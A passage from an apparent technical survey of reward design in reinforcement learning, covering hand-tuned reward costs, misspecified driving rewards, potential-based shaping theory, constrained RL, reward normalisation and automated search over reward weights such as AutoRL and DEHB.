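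Hadfield-Menell and colleagues originally used this reasoning to handle situations the designer hadn't anticipated. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. The training environment had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the weight in the written reward is no evidence of what the designer wants. A robot that takes this into account can avoid the lava by choosing a path that does well even under the worst of the plausible rewards. This worked in simulation, though without any human designers. However, the same caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The calculation also requires solving many planning problems, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of things the robot can measure.

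To check whether the merging step alone explained their results, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the rewards that people had tuned for all environments together. This improved those rewards, but the rewards tuned separately for each environment still had significantly lower regret.

The advantage of separate tuning shrinks or disappears when the individual environments are no easier than the whole set. Ratner and colleagues varied the gridworlds to find out when this happens:

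- When only a narrow range of weights worked in each grid, the improvement in regret was smaller and no longer statistically significant.
- When every grid contained all five terrains, the two methods performed about equally well, because the designer had to balance all five weights each time anyway. They were also about equal when each grid contained only two terrains, since weighing two against each other is easy either way.
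- With three, seven or nine grids instead of five, there was no significant difference in time. Separate tuning still gave lower regret and was still easier.

Across these variations, separate tuning took 25.7% less time on average, about half the saving in the main studies. The largest set had only nine environments, far fewer than someone designing a reward for a self-driving car would have to consider.

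### Computing

The computing time needed for hand tuning is roughly the number of rewards tried, times the number of training runs for each, times the length of a run. Papers often report only the length of a run. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) gives running times for Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. On one high-end graphics processor, training took about 6 hours for a set of 10 tasks and about 25 hours for all 50. If a designer tried ten versions of the reward on all 50 tasks, with three training runs for each version, the training would take 750 hours, or about a month, on that processor.

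For the largest projects, training repeatedly is not feasible. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone would come very late. OpenAI added rewards and penalties for events such as collecting resources or a character's death, and the paper has an appendix on their weights.

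They set up this reward at the start, using team members' knowledge of the game. They later made only minor tweaks when the game changed, and they report that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". So a complicated hand-written reward doesn't always need months of tuning. It presumably helped that the designers knew the game well and that the environment stayed much the same, apart from updates.

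The researchers also had little opportunity to try alternatives. The program trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. By the championship match, the training calculations had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second. The researchers estimated that these calculations accounted for only about 30% of the money spent on computing, and that most of the rest went on playing the games. They changed the program or the game environment about every two weeks. Restarting the training each time would have been too expensive, so they developed ways to transfer the trained network into the changed setup, which they called "surgery", and continued from there. Training another agent later without surgery took eight weeks.

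Berner and colleagues say that each experiment was so large and expensive that it was impractical to investigate every detail of the system. So although their reward weights were good enough to beat the champions, the paper can't show how much better or cheaper training would have been with different ones.

### Wrong behaviour that nobody notices

A reward can also contain mistakes that don't show up while the designer is tuning it. Knox and colleagues looked for one such mistake in driving rewards by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

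Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, and a parked car gets 0. Nobody tuning the weights would notice this as long as the trained policy rarely crashed. But if the policy got worse in heavier traffic, the reward would still favour driving over staying parked.

Raising the crash penalty to 55 fixes this comparison, since the crash now scores −50. But a successful trip scores 10, so five successful trips make up for one crash. A car that crashed once every 55 kilometres would score the same as one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for each of the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could break even while crashing 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

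One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real road safety isn't the right standard. Small crash penalties also have a practical advantage. If the penalty is large, a policy that still drives badly may learn not to move at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the value the designer wants as the driving gets better.

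Comparing a crash with a parked car tests a reward on one pair of outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to a set of outcomes with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the outcomes from best to worst, and a program ranks them by their return under the reward. The score is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for ties, where 1 means full agreement.

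In their example, a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth outcome is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of outcomes, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Calculating it doesn't require training an agent.

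The researchers tested the score with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. With the score, this rose to 93%, and their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers added a chart of the rankings, accuracy was 95% and the workload rating was 1.83. The average time per participant roughly halved with the score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured time didn't include ranking the outcomes. The ranking in this study came from the task score, so it was more reliable than a real expert's would be.

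Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore had 11 practitioners set all eight weights of the LunarLander reward. One researcher acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score. Training a policy during the session would have taken too long, so the researchers did it afterwards, with five training runs for each participant's final reward.

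| | Without the score (5 people) | With the score (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 50 | 44 |

People who saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were tiny, and the standard errors on the landing rates are 20 and 18 percentage points, so the size of the improvement in landing rate is very uncertain. The score made little difference to how much people adjusted the reward. If they had tested every adjustment with five training runs, 50 adjustments would have meant 250 runs for a single reward, though people would surely try fewer settings if each one took that long.

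LunarLander's default reward achieved 100% in the same test, so even with help, experienced people did worse on average than the default. One possible reason is that the score only measures whether a reward ranks finished attempts correctly, and a reward can do that and still be hard to learn from. The researchers also had a program fit the weights directly to the expert's 148 comparisons. With the resulting reward, 70% of landings were on the pad, about the same as for the people who had the score, and nobody had to adjust the weights by hand.

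All these comparisons depend on having the right situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) points out that designers usually discover a bad reward when they happen upon an environment where it fails, which may be after the robot is in use. The paper's program searches for such environments earlier. It keeps a range of plausible true rewards, using the same inference as inverse reward design, and proposes the environment where the designer's next answer should narrow that range the most. The designer then revises the reward to work in that environment.

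He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car changing lanes, using a reward with six terms. Fourteen robotics experts from their institution revised rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote for the program's environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, than those they wrote for random environments or the most crowded ones. The useful environments didn't always look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The program has to solve a planning problem for every plausible reward in every environment it considers. This was feasible in the small simulation, but He and Dragan say that naively replacing the planner with reinforcement learning is intractable.

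### Results that can't be compared

Hand-tuned rewards also make research harder to reproduce. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and conditions for ending an episode. For the other nine, they had to ask the authors for the missing details. Any of these details can change the learned policy, as the loitering example showed, so a team that copies only the published reward weights may be training on a different problem.

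Meta-World's developers wrote the benchmark's original rewards by designing one for picking up an object and placing it somewhere, then adapting it to the other tasks. New rewards later replaced these. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step on success, while the new one never exceeds 10. The tasks and the robot stayed the same, and papers continued to compare success rates without accounting for the new rewards.

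McLean and colleagues retrained several methods under both sets of rewards. The table shows success rates on the 10-task set for three methods that train one policy to do many tasks. The published figures come from Hendawy and colleagues' 2024 paper, which introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published | Retrained, old rewards | Retrained, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
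| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's. But the published score for Soft Modularization almost exactly matches its result with the old rewards, while MOORE's comes from the new ones. When both methods use the new rewards, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead, and with the old rewards it leads by 10 points. On the 50-task set, MOORE has a published lead of 12 points, but the two methods tie when both use the new rewards. The difference in rewards doesn't explain every discrepancy, since PaCo and MOORE both fell short of their published results even with the new rewards.

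Every multi-task method that McLean and colleagues tested did better with the new rewards, probably because these have a similar scale across tasks. The effect was less consistent for methods that learn to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. MAML did about equally well with either set, while RL² did much worse with the old rewards.

Some researchers had noticed the change years earlier. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that its baseline results differ from those in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had rewritten many of the rewards after users reported problems. McLean and colleagues also blame the habit of copying results from earlier papers instead of running the methods again, which is understandable because training can take up to 25 hours. Their new release of Meta-World lets researchers choose between the two sets of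 rewards.

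## Can shaping be designed so that it needs no retuning?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and could then turn back without being penalised.

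A penalty for riding away might have stopped this, but someone would have had to choose its size and check it again in the next environment. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping under which riding in circles never pays, whatever the environment. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. It could be minus the distance to the goal, for example. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this on top of the task reward:

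F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, A and B, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.99. Moving from A to B earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and moving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes a step later, so it is discounted to 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, and the round trip adds up to exactly 0. With a plain bonus of 1 for each move from A to B, the agent could repeat the trip forever and collect 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, which is more than it would get for reaching a goal worth 10.

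### Why the extra reward cancels out

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain. Over N steps:

added return = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows if the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies keep the same ranking.

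Ng and colleagues proved that if the shaping term has this form, with a fixed Φ and the same γ that the agent uses for its returns, a policy is optimal under the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal under the task reward. They also proved that if the term has any other form, there is some environment in which it can make a worse policy the best one. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, because the cancellation applies to every policy.

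A bonus that isn't potential-based may still be harmless in a particular environment. The bonus of 0.1 points per step for standing beside the goal did no harm with a limit of 50 steps, but it did with a limit of 200. A potential-based version could give the squares beside the goal a potential of 1 and all other squares 0. At γ = 0.99, arriving beside the goal then adds 0.99 points, and each step of waiting there subtracts 0.01. Waiting doesn't become worthwhile with a limit of 200 steps or 1,000, so the designer doesn't have to retune the term when the limit changes.

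The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. LunarLander gives the agent the change in its running score, S(s′) − S(s), which has no γ in it. This equals a potential-based term plus a remainder:

S(s′) − S(s) = [γS(s′) − S(s)] + (1 − γ)S(s′)

An agent that learns with γ = 0.99 therefore also receives 1% of its current score at every step. At the start of a descent, the distance term alone makes this a penalty of about 1.4 points per step. The penalty gives the agent an incentive to hurry, which the theorem doesn't cover.

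### The end of the episode

Most training episodes are finite, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term reverses the agent's choice. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can move to either of two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward.

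The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. That state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue. Grześ had proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this isn't enough, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

If the final potential is zero, shaping can guide the agent but can't make one ending better than another. In LunarLander, landing on the pad beats landing beside it only because of the distance term in the final score. If a designer converted the shaping to the potential-based form and set the final potential to zero, the agent would have no reason to prefer the pad, apart from fuel. The designer would first have to include landing on the pad in the task reward.

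### The same best policy, learned faster or slower

The theorem applies to any Φ, including a bad one. If a designer gets the sign wrong, so that the potential rises with distance from the goal, the best policy does not change, but the agent may take far longer to find it.

Q-values, which Q-learning and many other algorithms estimate, help show how a potential affects learning. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The estimates start at some initial value, often 0. After each step, the algorithm moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value in the next state.

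Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such agents. One receives shaping and starts with all Q-values at 0. The other receives no shaping and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). If both take the same first step, both estimates change by:

learning rate × (r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

The first agent receives the potentials through the shaping reward, while the second has them in its initial Q-value estimates. Their later updates also match, so the first agent's Q-values are always lower than the second's by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the same action has the highest Q-value for both agents, and they behave identically if they choose by comparing Q-values.

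A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. The proof of this equivalence is for agents that keep their Q-values in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that the equivalence still holds there.

The ideal potential Φ(s) would be V*(s), the highest expected return from each state. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward is, on average, zero for a correct action and negative for a mistake. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an approximation that depends on the environment. Klassen describes the potential Ng and colleagues chose for a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. They used minus the number of squares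 to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for moves in unintended directions. The 0.8 would be wrong for a grid where such moves were more frequent. For a grid where the agent has to collect flags in order, they needed a different potential, based on the number of flags collected and an estimate of the steps from start to finish.

Even using the optimal value function, V*, as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tried this on a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal when all Q-values started at 0, but it didn't learn the best route within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

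Suppose all Q-values start at 0, the task reward is −1 per step, and the shaping adds 0.05 for a step towards the goal and subtracts 0.05 for a step away. A good step gets −0.95 and a bad one −1.05. Both estimates fall below 0, so the agent prefers untried actions and works through all of them. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, good steps get 0.05 and bad ones −0.05, and the agent starts repeating good steps immediately.

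Müller and Kudenko make this correction through the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final one adds b to every reward except the last, and the theorem still holds. Their recommended value is:

b = (1 − γ) × (initial Q-value) − (usual reward per step)

They tested several values of b, using Q-learning on a grid and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on two standard control tasks, Mountain Car and Cart Pole. In Mountain Car the agent drives an underpowered car, and in Cart Pole it balances a pole on a cart.

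| Task | Reward per step | Recommended b | Values of b that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, initial Q-values of 1, γ = 0.95 | 0 until the goal | 0.05 | only 0.05 |
| Cart Pole | 1 | about −1 | 0 and below |
| Mountain Car | −1 | about 1 | 0 and 1, with 1 better |

A bad choice of b can stop the agent from learning, even though b carries no information about the task. The right choice depends on the task's rewards and the algorithm's starting point.

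The correction can also backfire. On a grid with a reward of −1 per step, the recommended b is about 1, which lowers every potential by about 20. Since the final potential has to be zero, the agent gets about 20 points whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out. In some runs, the agent learned to return to where an earlier episode had run out of time. Runs with this setting either succeeded very quickly or failed.

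The scale of Φ also affects learning. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the potential just before it is 5, the shaped reward for the last step is 1 − 5 = −4. The best policy still goes to the goal, but an agent whose Q-values start at 0 will at first learn to avoid it. Müller and Kudenko conclude that in this case the potentials should stay between 0 and 1. A designer who reuses a potential for a task with a smaller reward therefore has to scale it down.

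Shortening the time step can also make shaping penalize progress. At γ = 0.99, a step has to raise a positive potential by more than about 1% to earn a positive shaping reward. If a robot approaches its goal in steps that each raise the potential by 0.02, every step earns a positive shaping reward while the potential is below 1. If a new simulator divides the same movement into steps a tenth as long, each raises the potential by only 0.002 and earns a negative shaping reward wherever the potential is above about 0.2. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest rewarded improvement is the same everywhere. The growth rate must also be set, although values above the one they used made no difference in their experiments.

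All of this concerns how fast the agent learns. A badly scaled potential may still do less harm than a badly scaled ordinary term. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared the two on a simulated humanoid robot. Ordinary terms rewarded the value of Φ at every step, while potential-based terms rewarded increases in it. The potential-based terms made learning only slightly faster, but they were much less sensitive to their weights and so easier to tune.

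### When shaping provably saves experience

Policy invariance doesn't explain why shaping so often helps. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form and mostly write rewards that may change the best policy. The paper aims to prove when shaping reduces how much experience an agent needs.

They started with UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus for the rarely tried ones. Without any hints, such an algorithm has to visit practically every state, since the reward could be anywhere. In their version, the designer supplies Ṽ(s), a rough estimate of the best return from each state. The estimate may be too low, but only by a limited factor β:

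V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s) for every state s

The algorithm uses the estimate to scale the exploration bonuses and caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Suppose an agent stands between two corridors. The left one leads to a return of 1, and Ṽ is 0.3 at the entrance to the right one. With β = 1.5, the algorithm's estimate for the right corridor can't exceed 0.45, so the agent soon stops exploring it and every state reachable only through it. With β = 4, the limit is 1.2, so the agent has to explore the right corridor to find out whether it is better.

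They measured learning by regret, here added up over T episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main part of their upper bound is:

H × β × Ṽ_max × √(remaining states × actions × T)

H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest estimate, and the remaining states are those that the hints can't rule out. The standard algorithm's bound uses the total number of states, and H instead of βṼ_max. Based on this part of the bound, hints that rule out half the states would halve the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret.

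In small mazes, the version with hints had lower regret than standard UCBVI, and most of the gain came from limiting the estimates. The hints helped a lot in a maze with a useless corridor on one side of the start, but much less in a maze with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Changing β from 1.2 to 1.5 made hardly any difference, while very large values slowed learning. The designer doesn't have to know β exactly, because the algorithm can try several values as it learns, which worked about as well as knowing β except when β was large.

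The proof covers an algorithm that uses the hints in its bonuses and limits, so it doesn't directly show that adding a shaping term to the reward would help as much. Gupta and colleagues also made their hints by distorting the true V*, which a designer wouldn't have. But the result suggests that a good hint should make useless parts of the environment look clearly worse than the best route. Whether a hint does this depends on the environment. For example, a distance estimate that rules out half of one maze may rule out nothing in another.

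### Potentials that change during training

If nobody knows a good potential in advance, the agent might improve one as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can leave the best policy unchanged. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the program has to use matching versions of the potential:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the potential when the agent is in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The next step has to subtract Φₖ₊₁(s′), the same value used in the reward for arriving. If the program lowers Φ(B) from 1 to 0.5 after the agent arrives in B but before subtracting it for leaving, the lap from A to B and back earns 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the agent can again gain reward by going in circles.

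This mistake is easy to make with algorithms such as DQN and SAC, which store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the program updates only the arrival half of a stored reward, the terms no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sounder option, which is to recompute both halves with the current potential. Each version then gives a valid potential-based reward, but the learning problem changes slightly after every update, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how well the agent will learn under those changes.

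The agent's own estimate of how good each state is can also serve as the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) proposes this so that the designer doesn't have to work out a potential for each task, and proves that learning converges when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. With a sparse reward, though, the estimates may all be zero until the agent first succeeds, in which case shaping can't help it reach that success. Potentials learned from earlier tasks avoid this problem, but only if such tasks are available.

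Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme, called dynamic potential-based advice. It accepts any reward function as advice and learns a potential that reproduces it. The potentials belong to pairs of a state and an action, and the program trains them until, on average:

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the advice and also has the potential-based form. The scheme can't make every reward safe to add, since the advice could be the bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles, but the potential-based form made it appear to.

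Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). From any moment on, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a), which now depends on the action the agent is about to take. To rank actions by the task reward, the agent has to add back the current Φ(s, a). The original scheme added back the potential from the start of training, which was zero, so it corrected nothing. Adding back the current potential restores the correct ranking, but after enough learning it also removes the effect of the advice.

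Their alternative keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the advice. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 over training, so the final policy depends only on the task reward. Someone still has to decide how fast the weight falls. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

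Bonuses for exploring new states raise a similar problem, because they generally don't have the potential-based form and can change the best policy. *A Unified Framework* reviews a method by Forbes and colleagues that adds each bonus to the reward and cancels it before the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, canceling a 1-point bonus from 20 steps earlier would require subtracting 1.22 points. A later method, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only enough to keep worse actions from looking better. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires a lot of exploration, ADOPS preserved the benefit of the bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than training without bonuses. However, it relies on the agent's estimates of its returns, which can be wrong.

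### Limits in place of penalties

Many reward terms aren't there to guide the agent to the goal. The joint-force penalties in Ant and Humanoid, for example, discourage rough movement. A designer often has a limit in mind for such things, but has to express it as a weight, and the weight that keeps the robot within the limit depends on its body and on all the other rewards. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit directly:

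maximise the expected return, subject to average cost ≤ d

A common way to solve this is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, and to adjust λ during training:

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

Suppose the cost is 1 on every step in which a motor exceeds its rated force, and the designer allows this on up to 1% of steps. If the robot exceeds the limit on 5% of steps and η is 10, each update raises λ by 0.4. Once the rate drops below 1%, λ falls. A heavier robot may need a very different λ, but the program finds it within the same training run, while a designer tuning a fixed penalty would have to retrain for each value tried.

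Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses these yes-or-no costs so that a designer can write a limit as a share of the time. Roy also normalises the multipliers. Otherwise, if the agent couldn't meet a limit, λ would keep rising until the penalty far outweighed the task reward.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to several legged robots with different builds, and they report needing to tune only one reward coefficient. A limit on motor force changes from robot to robot, but an engineer can look it up in the motor's specifications, which is much quicker than finding a penalty weight by trial and error.

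Designers still have to choose the limits and the step size η, and to make sure the agent can meet all the limits at once. They also need a task reward that the agent can learn from. A robot that never moves can satisfy a limit on joint force, so constraints don't replace the shaping that helps it learn to walk.

### Normalising the size of rewards

Reward normalisation adjusts for the overall scale α. A common version keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's returns and divides every reward by it. If all rewards in a new environment are 100 times larger, the divisor soon becomes 100 times larger too, so the learning algorithm receives rewards of about the same size as before.

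Dividing the total reward by a single number doesn't change the relative weights of its terms, so it can't correct for a change in the units of only one term. If a new simulator gives the distance to the goal in centimetres instead of metres and everything else in the old units, the distance term becomes 100 times too large compared with the others.

Some programs instead limit every reward to between −1 and 1, which can change the task. In LunarLander, a safe landing would then earn 1 point, the same as touching the ground with one leg. Subtracting the average reward is also risky when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If each step earns −1 to encourage the agent to finish quickly, subtracting an average of −1 raises that reward to 0, which removes the penalty for taking longer.

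Normalisation can interfere with potential-based shaping. If the divisor doubles from 1 to 2 between the agent's arrival in B and its return to A, the agent gains 0.495 points from the lap, as it did when Φ(B) fell by half. The gain disappears once the divisor settles, but the divisor may still be changing quickly early in training, when the agent depends most on shaping.

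## Can a search algorithm find the reward weights?

A program can take over the trial and error of finding reward weights. The designer lists the reward terms, gives a range for each weight and supplies a task score. The program picks a set of weights, trains a policy with them, measures the policy's task score and uses the result to pick the next set. After a fixed number of tries, it returns the weights whose policy scored best.

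Researchers call this black-box search because the program has only the weights it tries and the resulting scores to work with. It can't calculate whether to raise or lower a weight, because an entire training run separates the weights from the score. Every try requires some training, so the main problem is to reduce the number of tries or the amount of training in each one.

### Early searches

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a list of 3,240 for Hungry Thirsty. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the list with genetic programming, which breeds formulas over many generations and favours those whose agents eat the most. When the formulas could use only hunger and thirst, the search found a better reward than the best one on the list, because it could use any numbers in the formulas. When they could also use the agent's position,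 the search was slower for about ten generations but then found a slightly better reward. Adding up to four meaningless random numbers as inputs slowed the search only a little. So this early method chose some of the terms as well as the weights. Niekum doesn't report how many training runs the search took.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggest in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that searching for rewards is most useful when the agent faces a range of environments, when its environment changes, or when it has little time to learn. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper, notes that the gain seems slight in an unchanging environment and larger when the environment changes or the agent is short-lived.

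Later, larger experiments used a handwritten reward formula and searched only for its numbers. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) taught a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a nearby point and to follow a path. The reward for driving to a point had six terms: time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and reaching the goal. The path-following reward had four terms, and the search also set distances such as how close the robot had to come to a waypoint to be counted as reaching it. When tuning by hand, the researchers had found path following very sensitive to these distances, and the robot learned to follow paths well only after the search included them.

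AutoRL trained 1,000 agents in 12 days, running 100 at a time. Each agent needed about 12 hours, so training them one after another would have taken about 16 months. AutoRL searched for the reward weights first and then for the neural network sizes, because searching for both at once would have involved too many combinations.

In the training building, AutoRL scored 0.90 at driving to a point, against 0.54 for a hand-tuned agent, and 0.56 at following a path, against 0.26 without shaping. Its advantage was smaller in three larger buildings that the robot hadn't seen. There, AutoRL succeeded 89% of the time at driving to a point and 98.7% at following a path, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% for the hand-tuned agents. Some of the gain may come from its better network sizes.

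Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, compared tuning reward weights with tuning hyperparameters on four simulated robots. They used up to 1,000 agents to tune the weights with the hyperparameters left at their defaults, and used the same search tool to tune the hyperparameters with the reward unchanged. On Humanoid with SAC, tuning the weights did 489% better than tuning the hyperparameters. The advantage was fairly small on the simpler robots, and with PPO, tuning the weights did better on only two of the four.

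### Changing the weights during training

All these searches train a new policy for every set of weights. Population-based training avoids this by changing the weights while a group of agents is learning. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used it to train agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III.

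Thirty agents played with and against each other. Each had its own point values for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged by an opponent. From time to time, the program estimated how likely one agent was to beat another. If an agent was too weak, it copied the better agent's policy, point values and hyperparameters. Each copied point value and hyperparameter then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before the next such change. Point values that helped agents win therefore spread through the group.

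The agents learned nothing when rewarded only for the final result. With the game's default points, which give 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, they improved but levelled off below strong human players. The agents that evolved their own points played much better than strong humans. These agents also had a different neural network and trained in a group, while the agents with default points trained against copies of themselves, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the evolved points.

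The program didn't have to restart training for each new set of weights, but each agent still played about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of continuous play. Because the policies learned while the weights kept changing, the final weights may not work for an agent starting from scratch.

### How the best weight depends on the hyperparameters

Faust and colleagues tuned the reward weights and the hyperparameters separately, holding one fixed while tuning the other. This finds the best combination only if the two don't affect each other much. Dierkes and colleagues checked this for PPO on LunarLander by varying one weight and one hyperparameter together and leaving everything else at its default. They tried 100 values of each and trained ten policies per combination, for a total of 100,000 training runs for a single pair.

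The best distance weight varied across much of its range as the hyperparameters changed. The best discount factor also depended strongly on the distance weight, as did the best λ, which controls how much PPO relies on actual rewards rather than its own estimates when judging an action. The best learning rate hardly changed with the distance weight. The best speed weight depended less on the hyperparameters, and the best tilt weight barely depended on them. The best tilt weight was mostly near zero, although the default is 100.

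The good settings for the distance weight also formed an irregular region, so bad settings could lie between two good ones, and some of the boundaries were sharp. A designer who changes one number at a time could easily get stuck, because reaching a better combination may require changing a weight and a hyperparameter together.

### How DEHB searches

To tune both together, Dierkes and colleagues used DEHB, a search method from Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021), in *DEHB*. It saves time by giving most candidates only a short training run. In an example from the DEHB paper, the search starts with 27 random candidates:

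1. It trains all 27 for 1 unit of time.
2. It trains the best 9 for 3 units.
3. It trains the best 3 for 9 units.
4. It trains the best one for 27 units.

Each of the four rounds uses 27 units, so the total is 108, the same as four full training runs. Training all 27 candidates in full would take nearly seven times as much.

Stopping weak candidates early can discard one that starts slowly but would have won in the end. For instance, a walking reward that heavily weights staying upright might produce little distance early on but a better walk later. DEHB therefore repeats the process with fewer candidates and longer minimum runs, which gives some slow starters time to improve.

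After the first round of random candidates, DEHB creates new ones by differential evolution. It takes three existing candidates, a, b and c, and calculates:

new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

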